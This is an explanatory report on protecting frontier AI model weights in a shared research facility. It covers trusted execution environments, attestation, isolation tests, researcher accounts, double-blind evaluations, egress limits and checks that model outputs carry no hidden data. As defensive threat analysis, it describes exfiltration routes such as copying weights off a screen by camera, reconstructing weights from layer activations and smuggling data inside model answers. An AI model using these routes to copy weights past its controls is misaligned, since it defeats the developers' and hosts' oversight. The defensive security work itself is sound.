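Walls and locked doors protect the weights from outsiders but do little to protect a developer from the host's own administrators, who can normally read anything in the memory of the machines they run. Confidential computing is meant to stop them from doing so. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains how to use it for answering prompts.

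The method relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. Even the computer's operating system can't read the TEE's memory, and the tools programmers use to watch a program run are switched off. A TEE is sometimes called a secure enclave, but it is much smaller than a weight enclave, which may contain many machines with TEEs.

In a research facility with a separate host, the process would go roughly as follows.

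1. The developer and the host agree on a small program that will load the model and run it. Both read the source code to make sure that it doesn't leak the weights.
2. Each of them turns the source code into a finished program independently. If the two results are identical, neither party has added anything. They record the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program.
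3. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the host. The key stays in a key management system, which will release it only to a program with the right fingerprint.
4. The host starts the program in a TEE. The hardware takes the fingerprints of the program, the operating system and the start-up process, then signs them with a secret built into the machine. The signed result is the attestation. It also contains a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this TEE can read.
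5. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and begins answering prompts. The host's administrators can turn the machine off, but they can't read its protected memory.

A performer can use the same attestation to check which program is running before sending confidential prompts. If the performer encrypts the prompts so that only the TEE can read them, the host won't see them either.

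The arrangement is only as secure as the control over the key. A cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient option, but anyone who takes over the account can change the service's rules and release the key to themselves. A developer can avoid that risk by running its own system, but this takes difficult engineering. The key can also be created inside the TEE and never leave it, though this makes loading the weights more complicated than in the steps above. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively making this last option necessary.

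A developer that doesn't fully trust a government host could control the release of the key itself. The host could then run the machines without its staff being able to read the weights, and the developer could refuse to release the key again after a restart. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key system offline except when the facility needs to decrypt the weights.

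### Limits of confidential computing

Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old, flawed version whose fingerprint is still on the approved list. The key system would then give that version the key, and the attacker could exploit the flaw. The host therefore has to remove each retired version from the list immediately.

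Accelerators are harder to protect because most confidential computing began with the central processor (CPU), while AI models run mainly on accelerators, which are separate devices. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE and can receive encrypted data. Others have to be attached to a TEE on the CPU, and data then travels between the two devices unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this second approach "is not airtight".

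Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current products fall short of that. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking both depend on a TEE in the CPU, so a flaw in the CPU can undermine the accelerator's protection too. Commercial makers also don't promise to withstand physical attacks. But the host's staff have physical access to the machines, and RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attack for SL4 and SL5. Until the hardware improves, the secured room and the two-person rules have to compensate for these weaknesses, so the developer still has to trust the host to some extent.

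Sharing accelerators among research teams adds another risk. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw that let one program read data another had left in an accelerator's memory, and RAND notes that this data might include model weights. A host can reduce the risk by giving each project its own machines for the length of a run and clearing their memory afterwards.

Confidential computing is also less suited to research than to a commercial service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only inference, not fine-tuning or interpretability. A program that loads a model and answers prompts rarely needs to change, so it is practical for two parties to audit it line by line. The true-and-false team might change its code every day, and each change produces a new fingerprint that somebody has to approve. The host could write one general tool for training probes, audit it once and let researchers change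 only its settings. But the more the tool allows, the harder it is to be sure that no combination of settings would leak the weights.

### Testing the boundary before the weights arrive

In 2026, several AI evaluations ran in environments that the people responsible wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. A network diagram shows what its designers intended, so a host has to test whether the equipment actually works that way, preferably before anything worth stealing is stored there.

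Many classified government networks test their isolation automatically, according to RAND. In the simplest version of the test, a program inside the network keeps trying to contact a server outside, and any message that arrives reveals a gap. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks, though it isn't clear how many networks that figure covers. The organisations running these networks have far more practice at isolation than an AI laboratory or a university, so a single successful test before the facility opens looks inadequate.

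The SL5 draft requires tests of whether data can get out, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. A facility whose users keep bringing new experiments would do well to run them continuously and after every change to the network. The tests should start from where researchers' code will run, since a machine in the administrators' office may be subject to different rules.

Thiergart and colleagues also want organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The buyer checks that the rest of the computer can't read the protected memory, that the attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware (its built-in control software). The risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list suggest similar tests for the key system. It should refuse to release the key when the host requests it with an altered program, a retired program, or a TEE in debugging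 mode, which lets an outsider watch what happens inside.

A full rehearsal would use a dummy file as large as the model. The host's security team, or preferably an outside one, would try to get the file out by every route it could think of. The developer could read the results before handing over the real weights.

### Lead times and open questions

The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Companies would prepare so that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a range of three to six months. The institute says current industry best practice does not reach SL5. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3, though she had no public data to go on.

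Secured buildings take a long time to construct, but chips with the necessary security features may take longer, because their makers have to design those features in before manufacturing starts. A research programme buys too few chips to influence their design, so it will have to use whatever the large AI companies persuade suppliers to build. A facility that opens in 2027 should probably aim for a level below SL5 and avoid decisions that would rule out SL5 later, such as choosing a building with no space for secured rooms.

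The draft may also change before then. A web copy outside the task force's official site lists an update on 4 June 2026 but still gives the version as 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). The task force does not appear to have published a later version.

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions. The first is whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and they concede that the best current methods are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. The third is whether long-distance links can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they can't, that would count against remote terminal rooms as well as distributed training, and researchers might have to travel to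 the data centre.

An appendix to the draft raises questions that affect the cost and credibility of a shared facility. One is whether a weight enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. The draft also lets an organisation's own security chief certify that the secured rooms meet the standard, but leaves open whether that certificate means much without a government inspection. A developer asked to put its weights in someone else's building would have good reason to insist on an outside inspector.

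Another question in the appendix is whether the planned checks on code can work for fine-tuning and interpretability. Signing each program separately isn't enough, because an attacker could combine several approved operations that are harmless on their own into one that leaks data. One proposed remedy is for the chip's firmware to enforce an approved order of operations. Another is to allow only larger, pre-verified blocks of code that can't leak data even when combined. Both are easier to apply to a service that repeats the same calculation than to 20 research teams that regularly need new ones.

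## Admitting researchers and running their code

Once the boundary is in place, the host can let researchers use the model. One example is a postdoctoral researcher on the true-and-false team, which has permission to study a few of the model's layers. She has to get an account, write an experiment for a model she can't download, have the host run it, and eventually give up her access.

### Getting an account

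A researcher applying for an account only has to show that she works on the project, because the host has already approved her team's list of operations. If she also works for another performer, she should get a second account. A single account with both projects' permissions would let her combine operations that nobody had reviewed together.

The more damage she could do, the more thoroughly the host should vet her. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels by their access to protected models and critical systems. People at the lowest level pass baseline checks, sign a standard confidentiality agreement and face periodic monitoring. At the top two levels, the organisation interviews candidates and their references, verifies the answers and monitors staff more intensively. Some obligations continue after the person leaves. The postdoc never handles the weights file, so a low or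 middle level seems right if she works outside the secured rooms. But these levels are meant for an organisation's own employees. The university employs the postdoc, so its contract should require it to report any concerns to the host.

Her account should expire when the project ends unless somebody extends it, so that it doesn't stay open if forgotten. Hurel and colleagues' security principles include time-bound access and assuming that a breach will happen. For the postdoc, the second principle means planning for a thief who logs in as her. If the account also requires a physical security key, a thief can't log in with a stolen password alone. A thief who gets both can still reach only the few layers her project uses.

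Before her first run, a researcher needs some training on how to submit an experiment, which results the host won't release, and whom to call if she loses her key. The host can teach this on an open model that runs behind the same software, so that she makes her beginner's mistakes on a model that doesn't need protection.

### Four ways of working

| Way of working | What the researcher can do | How it fails |
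|---|---|---|
| Secured reading room | Work freely on the room's own machines and see each result at once | She remembers secrets, smuggles in a device, or finds the journey too long and drops the project |
| Locked-down laptop | Work live from her own office through a picture of a remote screen | A camera records the screen, or an attacker takes over the laptop |
| Batch submission | Write any experiment as ordinary code, which the host reviews and runs | Reviewers miss a hidden leak, or every small correction has to wait for another review |
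| Restricted interface | Combine pre-approved operations without waiting for a reviewer | The experiment needs an operation that isn't on the list, or a combination of harmless operations leaks data |

A host can combine controls on the person (reading rooms and laptops) with controls on the code (batch submission and restricted interfaces). For example, it can give a researcher a laptop that connects only to a restricted interface.

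Volkov and colleagues think reading rooms could easily be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies. They suggest sharing the secured rooms that some universities already have, or setting up temporary ones on demand. They add that a room needs enough computing power to run the latest models, or a link to it, which could help academics who otherwise have no access to that much computing power. They say the rooms provide a lot of security for little investment, but a room that has to meet the SL5 draft's requirements may not be cheap.

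Volkov and colleagues propose software that watches laptops for unusual activity and remotely locks any that seem suspicious. This should catch someone who suddenly opens thousands of files at night. It is less likely to catch a patient thief, because researchers often do unusual things for good reasons and the host can't lock them all out.

A thief with a camera could also copy data from a screen far faster than anyone can read it. Suppose malicious code could read the weights and draw them on the screen as a grid of black and white squares, each four pixels wide. A high-definition screen has room for about 130,000 squares. A camera that captured ten such pictures a second would record roughly 160 kilobytes a second and would need about ten weeks to copy one terabyte. A laptop therefore also needs controls that stop any code the researcher runs from reading the weights and drawing them.

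### Writing code against dummy data

Batch submission and restricted interfaces both require researchers to write an experiment before they have seen the model they are experimenting on. Researchers who use confidential data have dealt with this problem for years. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patients' health records in England, routinely uses dummy data. The researcher describes the data a study needs, and the software generates fictional patient records that fit the description. The researcher writes and debugs the analysis on these records, then submits the code to run on the real ones without ever browsing them.

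*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at the French video site Dailymotion, in which outside researchers tested whether the site's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion stored data about its videos, including how strongly the algorithm recommended them, on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to write their code with. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of their method, and Dailymotion reviewed it and allowed it to run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real data, Dailymotion did not need an extensive legal review.

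The trial handled the proposals, approvals and results with PySyft, an open-source library from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined and EleutherAI, an AI research group, have also demonstrated using PySyft to investigate a language model's non-public training data.

Researchers can use dummy data to check that their code runs, but not to predict its results. For example, if the software generates each patient's age and blood pressure separately, the two will be unrelated in the dummy data even if they are related in real patients. The postdoc has a better substitute, because an open language model also processes language and may represent true and false statements in a similar way to the closed model. But her probe may work best in a different layer of the closed model, so she will probably need several runs on that model just to find the right layer.

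### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The postdoc could do much of this work through a restricted interface if it let her write her own changes to the model's internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar working system. NNsight is a programming library on the researcher's own computer. It sends experiments to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs them on large models it keeps loaded on its servers.

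In one example, a researcher gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of the model's internal numbers to 10. This inverts the meaning of the answer, so the model produces, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". NDIF runs such an experiment as follows.

1. The researcher writes the change in ordinary Python, the language most AI researchers use. Three lines are enough. Nothing runs yet, because NNsight only records the operations.
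2. NNsight turns the recording into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where each connects to the model. Some connections read a value from the model and others write one back. An experiment can't use a value from late in a run to change an earlier step of that run, because the model has already finished that step.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The researcher requests this by adding a single setting to the code.
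4. The server passes the graph to the right model. A very large model is spread over many accelerators, and each of them receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
5. The model runs, and the server carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
6. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked with a "save" command. Other intermediate values stay on the server.

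NNsight can also use the researcher's own computer to check the size and type of many values before sending anything, which catches some mistakes without using the model.

The interface isn't very restrictive. It covers all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and researchers can also use it to calculate gradients, change weights and run training loops. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it can express any experiment researchers could write with PyTorch's own tools for intercepting a model's calculations. Their system handles models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just storing them takes at least 11 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes additional memory. Few university groups can afford that many accelerators.

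Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers to find out what such groups study instead. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open models were available by then, so the team suspects that cost and engineering difficulty were part of the reason. Some researchers may also have chosen small models because they found them easier to understand. A service that removes the engineering work would make it easier to find out whether that is so.

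NDIF has served open-weight models, so it tests whether researchers can work this way but not whether a secret model would stay secret. Researchers choose what to save, so one with unrestricted access to a secret model could save the inputs and outputs of each layer in turn and solve for the weights, using the method described earlier for a single layer.

A host with a secret model would need to check each graph before running it. This is easier than reviewing an ordinary program, because the graph lists every operation and every value it will return. For the postdoc, the host could accept graphs that read the approved layers and return a probe of 8,000 numbers, and reject graphs that return the activations themselves. She could still cheat by calculating one row of a weight grid and labelling it a probe. But at one row per run, copying a single grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights would take 8,000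 runs, and a large model has hundreds of grids. A limit on the number of runs would make copying the model this way impractical.

### OpenMined's trial with Anthropic

Researchers sometimes have secrets too, such as the hacking team's tasks, which the developer could use to train its next model. In 2024, OpenMined tested a way to protect both sides' secrets with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

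The institute wanted to run biology questions through Anthropic's model without revealing the questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights private. They used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI publicly released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential ones. Each side also provided a mock version of its asset for use in writing the code.

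The researcher submitted the evaluation code with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Staff at the institute and at Anthropic read and signed the code, so Anthropic could see how the evaluation worked but not its questions. The model and the questions were then sent over encrypted connections to a TEE on Microsoft's cloud, and attestation showed both sides which code the TEE was running. Only the researcher who had started the run received the result. The TEE then shut down and deleted what remained.

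Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in place. Trask and colleagues report that, with everyone on one call, writing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the remaining time reaching agreement. If 20 performers each submitted one new experiment a day, joint review at this speed would take about nine hours a day.

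Five questions and an old model say little about how the system copes with a frontier model. Trask and colleagues list several problems that a larger version would have to solve:

- A large model needs many accelerators, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about how the model works.
- Somebody has to schedule long jobs, track their progress and agree who pays.
- The outside researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test. The team suggested using NNsight for this.
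- Participants had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the padlock that shows a website is secure.

Beers and Toner thought that scaling up would take significant engineering but that the basic research was finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more cautious, saying that techniques like this need significant efficiency improvements before they are viable for frontier models. Trask and colleagues found that the protected accelerator reduced performance by less than 5 per cent, so speed is probably not the main obstacle when a model only answers prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial missed the central milestone because neither side put real secrets into the machine.

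### Tests with a real secret model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published in August, reports that Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts that no model had processed before. These prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

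*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), explains how two parties can approve code that contains secrets. Either party may hide part of its code, as long as that part uses only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers can't send anything over a network, so hidden code built entirely from such functions can't either. The approved result could still carry information out, so the parties also have to agree on what it may contain.

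In practice, some code escaped both inspection and the approved list, because Google's software for running Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering for the project to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted this. It also had to trust Google's services to sign and verify the attestation, although Google owned the model and ran the cloud. A government host could improve on this by using a verification service that the developer doesn't control.

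The model was small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, and the evaluators used only prompts and outputs. So the test is much more relevant to the hacking team than to the postdoc. As in 2024, the human steps took longer than the computation, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

### Pour Demain's test with access to internals

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that works on AI policy, has tried to extend this kind of protection to a model's internals. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025), like Casper and colleagues, called for tests that go beyond a model's outputs. Tlaie then worked on a design in which the auditor's code runs with the developer's weights inside a TEE. The auditor can record activations, change them, calculate gradients with respect to the input, and see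 which of the model's specialised parts handle each piece of text. Separate controls restrict and monitor what leaves the TEE.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of the design. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the protected machines, so they have an interest in the design's success. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 accelerators, and used vllm-lens, a library from the UK AI Security Institute, to copy out activations as the model ran.

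Confidential computing made runs with vllm-lens 33 to 38 per cent slower, compared with about 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. In ordinary use, the software saves time by recording the hundreds of instructions that a computer's main processor would send an accelerator for each token, then replaying them with a single instruction. But vllm-lens can't copy activations out of a replayed recording, so it turns this feature off. The processor and accelerator then exchange many more messages, which confidential computing has to encrypt.

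McCann-Sayles and Verma give run times for another setup that separate these effects.

| How the model runs | Unprotected | Protected | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recordings | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Without recordings | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Without recordings, copying activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Copying the activations itself takes little time, but turning off the recordings makes the model about three and a half times slower even without protection. A protected run that copies activations therefore takes almost five times as long as an ordinary unprotected one. The headline figure of 33 to 38 per cent leaves out most of this slowdown because it compares protected and unprotected runs that both have the recordings turned off. Software that kept recordings for every layer except the ones under study could recover some of the lost time, which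 would help the postdoc a good deal because she needs only a few layers.

The test shows that the tools work together on a very large model, but not how well the interface protects secrets, since anyone can download GLM-5.1. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a very similar design, considers the confidential-computing hardware ready for use but says the layer for examining a model's internals still needs to be built and tested.

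### Keeping performers apart

The 20 performers may compete for grants and publications, so they won't want one another to see their prompts, code or unpublished results. Keeping their work separate also limits the damage if an attacker takes over one account. Hurel and colleagues recommend a need-to-know principle, which in a shared facility means each project should have its own storage and encryption key. The queue of waiting jobs should also hide other teams' job titles, since a title may reveal an idea.

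The model itself is the difficult part because it is expensive to duplicate. Giving each performer a separate copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 220 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 11 for a single copy. NDIF instead lets many researchers run experiments on the same loaded model at the same time. When one of them changes an activation, the change applies only to that researcher's run.

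With open models, a fault in this sharing would mostly spoil experiments. In a secure facility, it could also expose one team's data to another. Even without a fault, a team might notice from slower responses that another team was running a large job. A cautious host could load one copy, let the teams take turns using it and clear the working memory between turns. This would be slower than NDIF's method but much cheaper than running 20 copies. Teams that change weights, such as the legal-documents team, would still need their own copies while they worked.

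Reviewers can also spread ideas between performers, because they read everyone's code, so the host shouldn't use one performer's staff to review another's experiments. If the developer also has to approve the code, a performer may want to black out the sensitive parts, as Trask and colleagues propose, or use a pre-approved tool so that the developer sees only the tool's settings.

### From first result to closed account

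The postdoc has developed her experiment on an open model and sent it to the facility. The software confirms that the experiment uses only the layers she was approved to use, then trains the probe next to the model. The probe and its accuracy go to output checking, and if they pass, she has her first result.

The facility should record who ran what, when, and on which version of the model, and how much data came back. In the 2024 trial, OpenMined gave both sides a shared log where they could verify every action. With 20 performers, each should see only its own part of the log, because prompts and code can reveal as much as results. The host's security team can look for suspicious patterns in the times, operations and data sizes without reading the experiments. Administrators shouldn't be able to edit the log, because a dishonest one could erase evidence.

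When the project ends, the host has to close her login, cancel any jobs still waiting to run, disable passwords stored in her scripts and delete the project's copies of the model. OpenMined's trial avoided most of this work by shutting down the whole TEE after one evaluation, but a project that lasts months needs storage that persists between runs. If the postdoc changes jobs before the end date, her university may be the only party that knows, so the university's contract should require it to tell the host the same day.

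## Limiting and checking what leaves the facility

Suppose a postdoc wants to copy a probe from the weight enclave to her own computer. The file must fit under the enclave's egress limit, which caps how much data can leave, and then pass output checking. The limit protects the model weights because they are so large. Checkers review the files that are small enough to fit under it.

### Why size helps the defender

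Model weights are large enough that a cap on outgoing data can slow their theft, whereas many other secrets could leave a building in seconds. If the only link out of the enclave carries 1 GB a day, an intruder who had taken over every machine inside would need 1,000 days to send out a full copy of a terabyte of weights. This holds even if vetting, code review and monitoring have all failed, as long as the data has no other way out.

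*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of limiting outgoing data to a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt also pointed out that text compresses better than weights. A developer can therefore compress the model's answers before they leave and set a tighter limit.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume 1 TB of weights and 50 research teams, which 20 performers could easily have between them.

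| Daily limit | Time to send a full copy | Time if the file shrinks tenfold | Each team's daily share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 100 days | 10 days | 200 MB |
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 100 days | 20 MB |
| 100 MB | 10,000 days | 1,000 days | 2 MB |

The third column allows for rounding, which can shrink a file of weights, as it did with the one that leaked from Mistral. Rounding each weight from two bytes to half a byte makes the file four times smaller, so assuming a tenfold reduction is cautious.

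A limit of 1 GB a day averages about 12 kilobytes a second, less than twice the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. But a team's 20 MB share holds over three million words of plain text, so a team that only needs to export text would rarely notice the limit.

Over a three-year programme, however, 1 GB a day adds up to slightly more than 1 TB. The host should therefore also set a total limit for each project and investigate any team that uses much more than its work seems to need. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that a leak lasting months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value. That is a reasonable hope for a commercial secret, since better models appear quickly, but it is less reassuring if the model could help someone build a weapon, because an old model could still do that.

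A research facility can set a much lower limit on outgoing data than a commercial service can. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. A limit high enough to let all that text through uncompressed would also let a thief copy out the model in about a day. A facility that serves only 50 teams can set its limit a thousand times lower. This is a good reason to run research on separate machines, even if the developer hosts it at its own site.

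One reader of their post objected that somebody would notice a thief using the whole limit, because every customer's request would fail for 24 hours. In practice, a careful thief can use only the capacity that nobody else is using. At a research facility this could be most of the limit, especially at night, so the host should keep the limit close to what the teams use.

### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

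Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

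In a longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic described this control as experimental, whereas many of its other new measures followed established practice. It said that it may eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks, and that egress limits help it prepare for this. Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which made suspicious traffic easier to detect. A research host would have to do the same, since backups, activity logs and software updates can all create traffic across the boundary.

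Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. An intruder who controls the network software could switch off a software limit but couldn't speed up a slow physical link. The SL5 draft says each organisation should set its own limit based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. An appendix lists specific thresholds as an open question.

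The limit applies at the edge of the weight enclave rather than the edge of the larger network around it. Researchers on locked-down laptops receive a live picture of a screen, which needs far more than 12 kilobytes a second, but the picture comes from the outer network and so doesn't count towards the limit. The thief with a camera, who needed about ten weeks to copy a terabyte from a screen, would now need 1,000 days, because the weights would first have to leave the enclave.

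The draft's approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say the organisation needs other controls if this assumption is false.

### Outputs that are too large or too small

Interpretability research can easily break that assumption. For example, a model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer generates 2 MB of activations for each token. A million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, produce 2 TB of activations, twice the size of the weights. Sending them out would use up the whole facility's limit for 2,000 days.

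The analysis therefore has to happen inside the enclave. A probe for one layer is about 10,000 numbers, or 20 KB, which is a hundred-millionth of the size of those activations. The postdoc could take out a thousand such probes without exceeding her team's daily share, but she should not be allowed to, for reasons unrelated to size.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several other ways to save capacity. The host can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send only what the researchers need. The protected model could also write an experiment plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

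Suppose each of the hacking team's 900 runs produces 100,000 tokens at four bytes each. The total would be 360 MB, which would use up 18 days of the team's share. If nine tenths of this is reasoning that can stay in the enclave, exporting the rest would take less than two days. The team also wants to study the reasoning, so the host would have to let it search the full text inside the enclave and take out selected passages.

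Compression also reduces the amount of data that has to leave the facility. A language model can predict much of a text, and a compressed file needs very little space for tokens that were easy to predict. According to Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, this method reduces Wikipedia text to about 10 per cent of its size, compared with about 33 per cent for gzip, a common compression program. A small general model reduced chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their size, and versions specialised by topic reduced them to 9 per cent. The compression is lossless, so the original text can be recovered exactly.

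They also tried methods that do not preserve the exact text. Asking a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced them to about 3 per cent of their original size. In a more extreme method, a weaker model outside the boundary drafts an answer, then improves it by asking the stronger model ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten one-bit replies have to leave. Depending on the test, this closed between 7 and 72 per cent of the gap between the two models, and the team does not consider it ready for use. It would be unsuitable for most research anyway, because researchers would not receive the exact text they wanted to study.

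An egress limit gives less protection to smaller models. A model that fits on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, like the one Google DeepMind used in the double-blind tests, could be copied out in 80 days at 1 GB a day, or in eight days if the file were compressed tenfold. The host should base the limit on the smallest model it needs to protect.

A daily limit on outgoing data protects adapters less than it protects a model's full weights. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that works alongside the original ones, and fine-tuning often trains an adapter instead of changing the original weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put the usual size at 10 to 200 MB, and calculate that a 100 MB adapter could leave in 2.4 hours under a limit of 1 GB a day. Within one team's share of 20 MB a day, it would take five days. Decryption keys and research ideas are smaller still. To protect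 these, somebody has to check the contents of outgoing data.

### Checking that the text came from the model

Text is the most common output and the hardest to check by reading. An intruder who controlled the machine running the model could hide data in its answers while keeping them normal in appearance. Inference verification can detect this by running the model again.

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model on the same prompt with the same seed should give almost the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues base their system on this repeatability.

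1. A server between the model and its users records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server chooses some of the answers at random and checks them against a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates any answer that differs more than it should.

Honest runs also differ a little because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In the team's experiments, this left the next token uncertain at only about 2 per cent of positions. The checking software estimates how likely an honest run would be to produce each token, then flags any that rounding can't plausibly explain.

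Counting the tokens the software would accept at each position gives an upper bound on how much hidden data an answer could carry, whatever method the intruder uses. Nothing can be hidden where only one token is acceptable, and a choice between two can carry at most one bit. In general, *n* acceptable tokens allow at most log₂ *n* bits, and adding these up over all positions gives the maximum for the whole answer.

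Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, the check reduced the amount of data an intruder could smuggle out in text to less than 0.5 per cent of what would be possible without it. A theft that would otherwise take one day would therefore take more than 200 days.

The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as below 1 per cent, but the main text gives it as 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a million honest tokens could produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate, or about 100 at the second. A host would need to measure the rate on its own model before deciding how many staff it needs to investigate alarms.

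The guarantee also holds only if the checking server is free of intruders, nobody can alter the records, and nobody can predict which answers the server will check. The intruder must have no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that prompts chosen by an attacker might leave more tokens uncertain than ordinary conversations do.

A research facility produces so little text that it could probably check all of it. The checking server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate is three to five times more efficient for short texts. At that rate, checking everything would add roughly a fifth to a third to the computing required. The server also has to be in the enclave, because it needs a copy of every model version whose output it checks, including the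 fine-tuned ones.

Inference verification would suit the hacking team, which only samples from the model. It would be less useful for the postdoc, because it checks whether the machine did what the researcher asked, not whether the host should have allowed it. If her approved experiment returned a layer's activations, a second run would return the same activations and the check would pass, even though the output revealed far too much.

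Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic to make any alteration detectable, and the signing had already caught one rare, harmless fault. The update doesn't give a figure for how much hidden data could still get past the prototype, so the 2025 results on much smaller models are still the better evidence of what the method can do.

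### Output checking in data enclaves

For decades, secure facilities for confidential records have decided what researchers may take out. Many organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It breaks the decision to grant access into five questions, which apply with small changes to a facility for AI models.

| Part of the framework | Question in a data enclave | Equivalent for a frontier model |
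|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Does the experiment need the operations it asks for? |
| Safe people | Can the host trust the researchers to follow the rules? | The same |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | Does the boundary keep the weights in? |
| Safe data | How much could the records reveal about a person? | Which version of the model, and which layers, can the team use? |
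| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Could the results reveal the weights or anything else the host has to protect? |

A data enclave can make its records safer by removing names and addresses. A model facility has no good equivalent, because removing part of the weights would change the model that researchers came to study. The facility therefore has to rely more on the other four parts, including output checking.

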